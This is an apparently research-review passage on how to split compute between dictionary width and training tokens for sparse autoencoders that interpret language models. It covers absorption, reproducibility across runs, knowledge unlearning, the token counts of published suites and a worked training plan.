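The increase in absorption with training is statistically clear for ReLU but not for BatchTopK, which has only four configurations. In Matryoshka dictionaries, absorption decreases with training, presumably because their smallest group has to reconstruct the input without the more specific latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) supports the effect of width, reporting that absorption averaged over the 26 letters rose as ReLU and TopK dictionaries became wider and sparser.

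More varied data can also increase absorption when the number of updates stays the same. Koriagin and colleagues evaluated 24 of their Llama dictionaries, covering eight buffer sizes at each of three widths, all trained on 640 million presentations. As the number of unique activations grew, absorption rose for the dictionaries with 32,768 and 65,536 latents. Probing accuracy barely changed, and at every width it was close to its best value with only 20 million unique activations. Automated interpretability was always high and improved only slightly. These are single runs without error bars, so the evidence that absorption rose is weaker than the evidence that nothing changed dramatically.

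### Latents that another run would also find

Reproducibility behaves quite differently from probing, because it keeps improving with data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* pairs each latent of a short run with one from a run on 500 million tokens. A pair counts as a match only if separate comparisons of encoder and decoder directions choose the same partner and both cosine similarities exceed 0.7. The table gives the share of latents that match:

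| Subject model | Kind of SAE | 5M tokens | 25M tokens | 50M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Gemma-2-2B | ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | BatchTopK | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Qwen3-8B | ReLU | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | BatchTopK | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Pythia-160M | ReLU | 24% | 29% | 32% |

The strict matching threshold has a large effect. For Gemma's BatchTopK dictionary at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder comparisons gave the same partner for 67 percent of latents, but only 2 percent were close enough to count as matches. Latents therefore seem to move towards identifiable counterparts long before they match them. The paper's convergence theorem doesn't help decide how to split compute between width and tokens, because it keeps the width fixed, lets the data grow without limit and gives no rate of convergence.

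These percentages may overstate how much independent runs would share. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries. With thousands of latents, that would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same weights.

Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries from different random initializations. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents after 8 billion tokens, or about 244,000 tokens per latent. The share rose with training time and fell as either width or k increased. At a fixed budget, reproducibility therefore favors a narrower dictionary trained on more tokens. The width comparison used the same number of tokens for every dictionary, so the wider ones had fewer tokens per latent, which may explain part of the decline.

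A wider autoencoder can have a lower percentage of shared latents but more of them in total. If doubling the width cuts the shared portion from 42 to 30 percent, the number of shared latents rises by 43 percent. Latents without a counterpart in another run can also be useful. Paulo and Belrose found one latent in only one of two runs. It responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Whether another run would find the same latent may not matter to a researcher who needs one for a particular concept, but it should matter a lot to someone who treats the latents as the subject model's own concepts.

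### Unlearning

The evidence for a wider dictionary is strongest for unlearning. In the Gemma averages above, making the dictionary four times as wide raised the unlearning score more than training ten times as long did. At 65,536 latents, longer training also raised the score in all six set-ups. However, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* found this test more sensitive to configuration than any other, and width gave no consistent gain for ReLU dictionaries.

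Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, studied width directly. They fine-tuned four language models on invented author profiles, then trained ReLU dictionaries of 4,096 to 65,536 latents at every layer. To make a model forget one author, they suppressed the 50 to 500 latents that were more active on that author than on the others. Selectivity is the rise in loss on the target author divided by the rise on the authors to be kept:

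| Subject model | Selectivity, 4,096 latents | Selectivity, 65,536 latents | Damage to kept authors, 4,096 latents | Damage to kept authors, 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.3 | 2.0 | 42.1 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.6 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1.1 | 5.5 | 12.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 23.8 |

The damage columns show the rise in median perplexity, a measure of prediction error. Selectivity improved greatly in the two larger models but worsened slightly in the smallest. Hatua and colleagues link this to how well the latents separate the two groups of authors. In Llama, the overlap between the latents active on each group fell from 94 to 33 percent as width grew, while in GPT-2 Small it stayed at about 96 percent.

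In Llama, the wide dictionary had the better ratio, but it also did eight times as much damage to the knowledge of authors that the model was supposed to retain. Its intervention was far stronger overall. A fairer comparison would adjust the suppression until the damage was equal, which might shrink or increase the wide dictionary's advantage.

Width also changed the sparsity penalty. The training objective penalises the average activation, and for GPT-2 the penalty's coefficient shrinks as the dictionary widens. If the average is taken over latents, the penalty on each latent was 256 times weaker for GPT-2 at 65,536 latents than at 4,096, and 16 times weaker for Llama. The paper doesn't report how many latents were active, so some of the effect may come from lower sparsity. All widths were trained on the same small set of profiles, so the study can't show how width and training length trade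 off.

### Insensitive uses or insensitive tests

Flat probing and interpretability scores could mean that the split hardly matters for these uses, or that the tests can't detect the difference. The interpretability tests do have limited sensitivity. chanind-goodfire scored 200 latents per dictionary, with a spread of about 0.12 between latents. The standard error of the difference between two dictionaries' mean scores is then about 0.012, so the tests can't reliably detect differences below roughly 0.024. The tested dictionaries differed by at most 0.029.

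Probing is also noisy. Two runs with identical settings differed by 0.0084 in AUROC but by only 0.0001 in explained variance. Most of that noise comes from fitting the probes, so refitting them several times should make the test more precise without further SAE training.

Averaging over five runs largely solves this problem, and the effect of width is still very small. Vafaii and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.002 at their largest width, so their test could have detected a gain of 0.01. It did detect a gain for their own method, BeFOND, whose accuracy rose from 0.771 to 0.789 over the same widths. Standard dictionaries are also well below the maximum possible score. In the Goodfire grid they scored about 0.78, while a probe on the raw activations reached 0.93. For the concepts in these tasks, the split therefore seems to matter little with standard training recipes.

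However, the tasks cover very little of a wide dictionary. With five latents per task, 113 tasks use at most 565 latents, which is 0.1 percent of a dictionary with 524,288. The tasks mostly test concepts common enough to have labelled data sets. A narrow dictionary can already represent many of those, and the concepts that extra width adds are rarer. Templeton and colleagues' concept search in Claude 3 Sonnet is closer to the right test, and coverage in that search clearly grew with live width.

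BeFOND's results suggest that standard training also makes poor use of extra width, perhaps partly because rare features learn slowly. Vafaii and colleagues show that if feature frequency is inversely proportional to rank, plain gradient descent takes at least n times as long to learn the slowest of n directions as the fastest. With the Adam optimiser, under simplifying assumptions, the factor is at least √n. The same square-root dependence on frequency could explain OpenAI's slow growth in tokens to convergence. From 16,384 to 524,288 latents, √n rises from 128 to 724.

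BeFOND rescales the updates to remove this disadvantage. It also replaces the encoder with a repeated search for the active latents, which takes more compute per token. The experiments on Gemma don't separate the two changes, so the gain from width may come as much from the search as from faster learning of rare features.

### Choosing by the intended use

| Goal | Width | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
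| Detecting common concepts | Little effect from 16,384 latents upwards | Little effect beyond about 50 million |
| Latents that are easy to describe | Little effect | Little effect beyond about 50 million |
| General concepts without gaps | Narrower, except with Matryoshka | Fewer, except with Matryoshka |
| Latents that recur in other runs | Narrower | More |
| Removing knowledge | Wider, at least in larger models | Probably more |
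| Finding rare concepts | Wider | More |

In the Gemma comparison, the dictionary trained with the least compute detected common concepts about as well as one trained with 40 times as much. Someone who wants to detect common concepts can therefore use far less compute than it takes for the loss to level off, and may gain more from tuning k than from adding compute.

Reproducibility is a reason to make the dictionary somewhat narrower than the compute-optimal width and use the freed compute to train on more tokens. This raises the loss only slightly, because the loss is nearly flat near the optimum. Rare concepts need both more latents and more tokens, so a fixed compute budget limits how rare a concept the dictionary can capture.

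A team that wants both rare concepts and reliable general ones can change the type of autoencoder rather than how it divides compute. In the Gemma runs with 65,536 latents, k = 80 and 500 million tokens, switching from BatchTopK to Matryoshka cut absorption from 25 to 2 percent, while the share of prediction quality recovered fell only from 0.990 to 0.987.

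## Checking a planned or released dictionary

A researcher can start by dividing the number of training tokens by the number of latents, using figures from a plan or a published model card. If the subject model resembles Claude 3 Sonnet and few latents are dead, this ratio is roughly the number of training examples of the rarest concept in the dictionary.

### Token counts of published dictionaries

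Some of the suites released in 2026 used far fewer tokens than the best-known older ones. Alibaba Cloud reports 0.5 billion tokens for Qwen-Scope, which has 14 sets of dictionaries for seven Qwen models. One of these, for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, is 128K wide. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used exactly one billion tokens to train 65,536 latents on Qwen3.5-9B-Base. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* has one dictionary for each of Qwen3.8-27B's 64 layers, trained only on programming text.

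| Dictionary | Latents | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 15,300 |
| *Beyond Token Scale* | 65,536 | 1 billion | 15,300 |
| Anthropic's April 2024 default | 131,072 | 819 million | 6,250 |
| Qwen-Scope, 128K width | 131,072 | 500 million | 3,800 |
| Qwen3.8-27B-Scope | 40,960 | 110 million | 2,700 |
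| OpenAI's largest for GPT-4 | 16.8 million | 40 billion | 2,400 |

The Qwen-Scope row assumes a single pass over the data, and the last row takes OpenAI's "16 million" to mean 2^24.

The Llama-3.1 8B runs suggested a compute-optimal ratio of roughly 5,000 tokens per latent at 10^18 operations. Every Gemma Scope dictionary has a ratio well above that, and the dictionaries in the last three rows of the table have ratios below it. This is only weak evidence that those three are too wide for their compute budgets, because the best ratio could easily differ by a factor of four in another model.

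The ratio also doesn't show how many updates a dictionary received during training. Anthropic's default is 200,000 updates. With OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens, 40 billion tokens give about 305,000. Lieberum and colleagues used batches of 4,096 tokens for Gemma Scope, so even their narrowest dictionary received 977,000 updates.

The number of training examples can also differ from the number of tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* compares ordinary dictionaries with others that represent whole passages, and one variant computes a single loss per passage, whatever its length. The source of the text matters too. The Qwen3.8 suite includes checkpoints saved after 50 million tokens, before training continued on 60 million more. Its page recommends the earlier checkpoints for reconstructing the model's reasoning text, where their score on the suite's own measure dropped by 8.5 percent, compared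 with 16 percent for the later ones. More training on code seems to have made these dictionaries worse at reconstructing reasoning text.

Gemma Scope 2 has no row because McDougall and colleagues don't state its token counts. They largely kept the training method of the first release, so the earlier counts are a reasonable guess. The only firm clue is the rise in the sparsity penalty over the first 50,000 steps, which take 205 million tokens. A scaling fit that includes these dictionaries would need the actual counts.

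### Gemma Scope and the convergence law

*The Geometric Wall* compares Gemma Scope's schedule with OpenAI's finding that the tokens needed for convergence grow as n^0.65. It takes the narrowest dictionary as just converged after 4 billion tokens and scales up from there. A dictionary 64 times as wide then needs 64^0.65, or about 15, times as many tokens. That is 60 billion, and the million-latent dictionaries had 16 billion. The same calculation for every width gives:

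| Latents | Tokens used | Tokens needed under the law | Share of the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 4 billion (assumed) | 100% |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 6.3 billion | 127% |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 9.8 billion | 81% |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 15.5 billion | 52% |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 24.3 billion | 33% |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 38.1 billion | 21% |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 59.7 billion | 27% |

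The dictionaries with 524,288 latents come out as the least trained, slightly behind the million-latent ones.

These percentages depend heavily on when we assume the narrowest dictionary converged. If it converged after 1.07 billion tokens, 16 billion was exactly enough for a million latents. If it converged after 840 million, which is quite possible, the whole suite was trained for long enough. On Llama-3.1 8B, Koriagin and colleagues found that a dictionary of 16,384 latents gained less than 0.001 in explained variance between 640 million and 1.28 billion tokens. But their peak learning rate was more than four times the 7×10^−5 that Lieberum and colleagues used, and lower rates can make convergence much slower.

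The exponent also comes from a different setting, since Gao and colleagues measured it on TopK dictionaries for GPT-4, while Gemma Scope consists of JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2. With their GPT-2 small exponent of 0.6, the million-latent dictionaries had a third of the tokens they needed. With the exponent of 1.16 that follows from requiring a fixed number of activations per latent, they had only 3 percent. The estimate of a quarter is therefore rough. It is more certain that the widest dictionaries had a smaller share of the tokens they needed than the narrowest, because tokens grew only 4-fold across the suite while width grew 64-fold.

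By these standards, most Gemma Scope dictionaries were trained on a number of tokens between the compute-optimal and converged counts, which is the range Gao and colleagues recommend. Training them for longer would have taken a lot more compute. With 131,072 latents, one batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, so 8 billion tokens took about a day. Reaching the token count given by the law would have taken almost another day per dictionary, and for Gemma 2 9B the suite has dictionaries of this width at three sites in each of 42 layers, with several sparsity levels at each site.

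### Fitting width exponents to a released suite

When the widest dictionaries in a suite are the least trained, their losses are further above their converged values than those of the narrower ones. This undertraining flattens the curve of loss against width, so the fitted exponent is too small. If the formula includes a constant for irreducible loss, the fitted constant may also be too large.

The Llama grid shows how large this effect can be. Going from 16,384 to 131,072 latents, with 1.28 billion tokens for each, lowers the unexplained variance from 0.347 to 0.280. In a power law without a constant, that is a width exponent of 0.103. Now suppose that the wide dictionary had fewer tokens and the narrow one kept its 1.28 billion:

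| Tokens for the wide dictionary | Unexplained variance | Apparent width exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 billion | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 640 million | 0.289 | 0.088 |
| 128 million | 0.327 | 0.029 |

Halving the wide dictionary's training tokens lowers the exponent by about 15 percent, and cutting them to a tenth lowers it by more than 70 percent. Even an exponent of 0.103 may be too low, because the wide dictionary was still improving at 1.28 billion tokens.

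*The Geometric Wall* has to rely on such comparisons. At most layers, its exponents come from only two widths, 16,384 and either 65,536 (Gemma 2 2B) or 131,072 (Gemma 2 9B). The paper argues that the token schedule does not affect its main result, which links a layer's exponent to the geometry of its activations, mainly their intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which they vary locally) and curvature.

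The argument is sound if undertraining lowers the exponent by about the same amount at every layer. It might not, because earlier layers of GPT-2 small needed noticeably more tokens to converge. In the same paper, though, a formula fitted to the smaller model's layers explained 93.3 percent of the variation between layers in the larger model, almost as much as the 93.5 percent explained by a formula fitted to the larger model directly. By OpenAI's law, the wide dictionaries had 81 percent of the tokens they needed in the smaller model and 52 percent in the larger, so the difference in training length can't have shifted the exponents by much compared with the variation between layers.

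The paper's control experiment trains TopK dictionaries of 256 to 4,096 latents on each of 150 synthetic surfaces whose dimension and curvature vary independently. At every width, a dictionary counts as converged when its held-out error improves by less than 1 percent over four consecutive evaluations, 500 steps apart, or falls below 0.001. Training at each width ends when all 150 dictionaries have converged, or after 20,000 steps.

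Among the curved surfaces with more than six dimensions, dimension alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast the error fell with width, and curvature alone explained 9 percent. For the error at the largest width among these surfaces, curvature explained 51 percent of the variation and dimension 23 percent. So geometry can change the width exponent even without an uneven schedule. The control does not show what Gemma Scope's exponents would have been with longer training. Its rule is also imperfect because the learning rate falls to 5 percent of its peak during the run, which can make the error level off before the latents have settled.

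Gao and colleagues handled the same problem by leaving their 16-million-latent dictionary, which had not converged, out of the series that gives converged loss at each width.

Someone who has only a released suite can do something similar. Gemma Scope trained five widths, from 32,768 to 524,288 latents, on 8 billion tokens each at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, so a fit to those five at least compares equal token counts. A fit to the full suite can't separate the effect of tokens from that of width, because the width determines the token count. But the full suite can be used to test for undertraining. The token count doubles between 16,384 and 32,768 latents and again between 524,288 and 1,048,576, so if training length matters, the loss should fall more at those two steps than at the four between them.

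Resuming training is a more direct test. Lieberum and colleagues describe a learning-rate warmup but no later decay, so a researcher can continue from the released weights at the original rate, after a short warmup for the optimiser. If a few hundred million fresh tokens lower the loss of a wide dictionary but not a narrow one, the suite's width exponent is too small.

### A plan for 10^18 operations

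The plan below is for a subject model and layer similar to the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, with d = 4,096, k = 32, dense training and stored activations. The expected explained variance comes from the Llama grid, measured in the last two rows and interpolated in the first.

| Aim | Latents | Training tokens | Tokens per latent | Expected EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss | 65,536 | 320 million | 4,900 | 0.685 |
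| Converged latents | 32,768 | 640 million | 19,500 | 0.680 |
| Reproducible latents | 16,384, trained twice | 640 million per run | 39,000 | 0.652 |

For the lowest loss, the check is to compare the next doubling of tokens with the next doubling of width. Both take the same extra compute, so near the best split they should bring about the same gain. The Llama grid gives these gains for 65,536 latents:

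| Tokens so far | Gain in EV from doubling the tokens | Gain in EV from doubling the latents |
|---|---|---|
| 128 million | about 0.015 | 0.008 |
| 640 million | 0.0035 | 0.0115 |

The first entry is an average over the interval up to 640 million tokens. Compute is better spent on training longer at 128 million tokens and on widening the dictionary at 640 million. The best token count for this width is therefore between the two, which is consistent with the planned 320 million.

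On a new subject model, a researcher can run this comparison with 16,384 latents and 80 million tokens, the same ratio of tokens to latents as in the plan. The starting run and the two doubled runs together take about a third of the budget. If doubling the tokens gains clearly more, the planned dictionary is too wide, and if doubling the latents gains more, it is too narrow. At the end of the main run, explained variance should still be rising by about 0.01 per doubling of tokens. If it has already flattened, some of the compute should have gone into width.

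For converged latents, the researcher wants a flat curve. On the Llama grid, doubling the tokens of the 32,768-latent dictionary from 640 million to 1.28 billion added only 0.0007. A new run that still gains several times that much from its last doubling of tokens has not converged. The researcher should also compare decoder directions between checkpoints. If the directions of the less active latents are still changing while the loss is flat, the dictionary needs more tokens or fewer latents.

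The number of live latents should also be steady, but the method for reviving dead latents can interfere with those that rarely activate. *Beyond Token Scale* makes a latent eligible for revival after 5 million inactive tokens and monitors training health over 10 million. A latent that activates on average once every 10 million tokens has a 61 percent chance of being inactive for any given 5 million. Reviving it may pull it away from the rare feature it was learning. If the features of interest are that rare, the period of inactivity before revival should be several times longer.

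To find reproducible latents, the researcher spends half of the budget on a second run from a different random start. This barely lowers reconstruction quality, since a single run on 1.28 billion tokens would reach 0.653 instead of 0.652. The researcher then keeps each latent whose encoder and decoder directions both have a high cosine similarity to those of a single latent in the other run.

The similarity threshold for a match should be strict. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* gives three examples of paired latents from a short run and a long one. The pair with an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6 had unrelated descriptions, medical topics in one run and mathematical or code formatting in the other. The pair above 0.8 responded to comparative adjectives in both runs. Three examples are too few to set a threshold, but they suggest that the paper's value of 0.7 is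 not too strict.

Most of the dictionary will probably fail this test, since fewer than half of the latents recurred on the much smaller Pythia-160M, even with over six times as many tokens per latent. The useful part is therefore the subset of latents that match. To judge whether the aim is achievable, the researcher can measure the share of latents that match at 320 million tokens and again at 640 million. If that share has levelled off at a low value, narrowing the dictionary or reducing k is better than adding tokens.

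A high share can also be misleading if both runs had the same random start, so the researcher should check for the sign of this, which is that most matched latents have the same index. Two runs on the same stored activations show only that the latents survive a change of random start, not a change of data. The researcher can try the method on Gemma Scope 2 before training anything. At four layers of each model, McDougall and colleagues released extra dictionaries trained from different random seeds, for one combination of width and sparsity.
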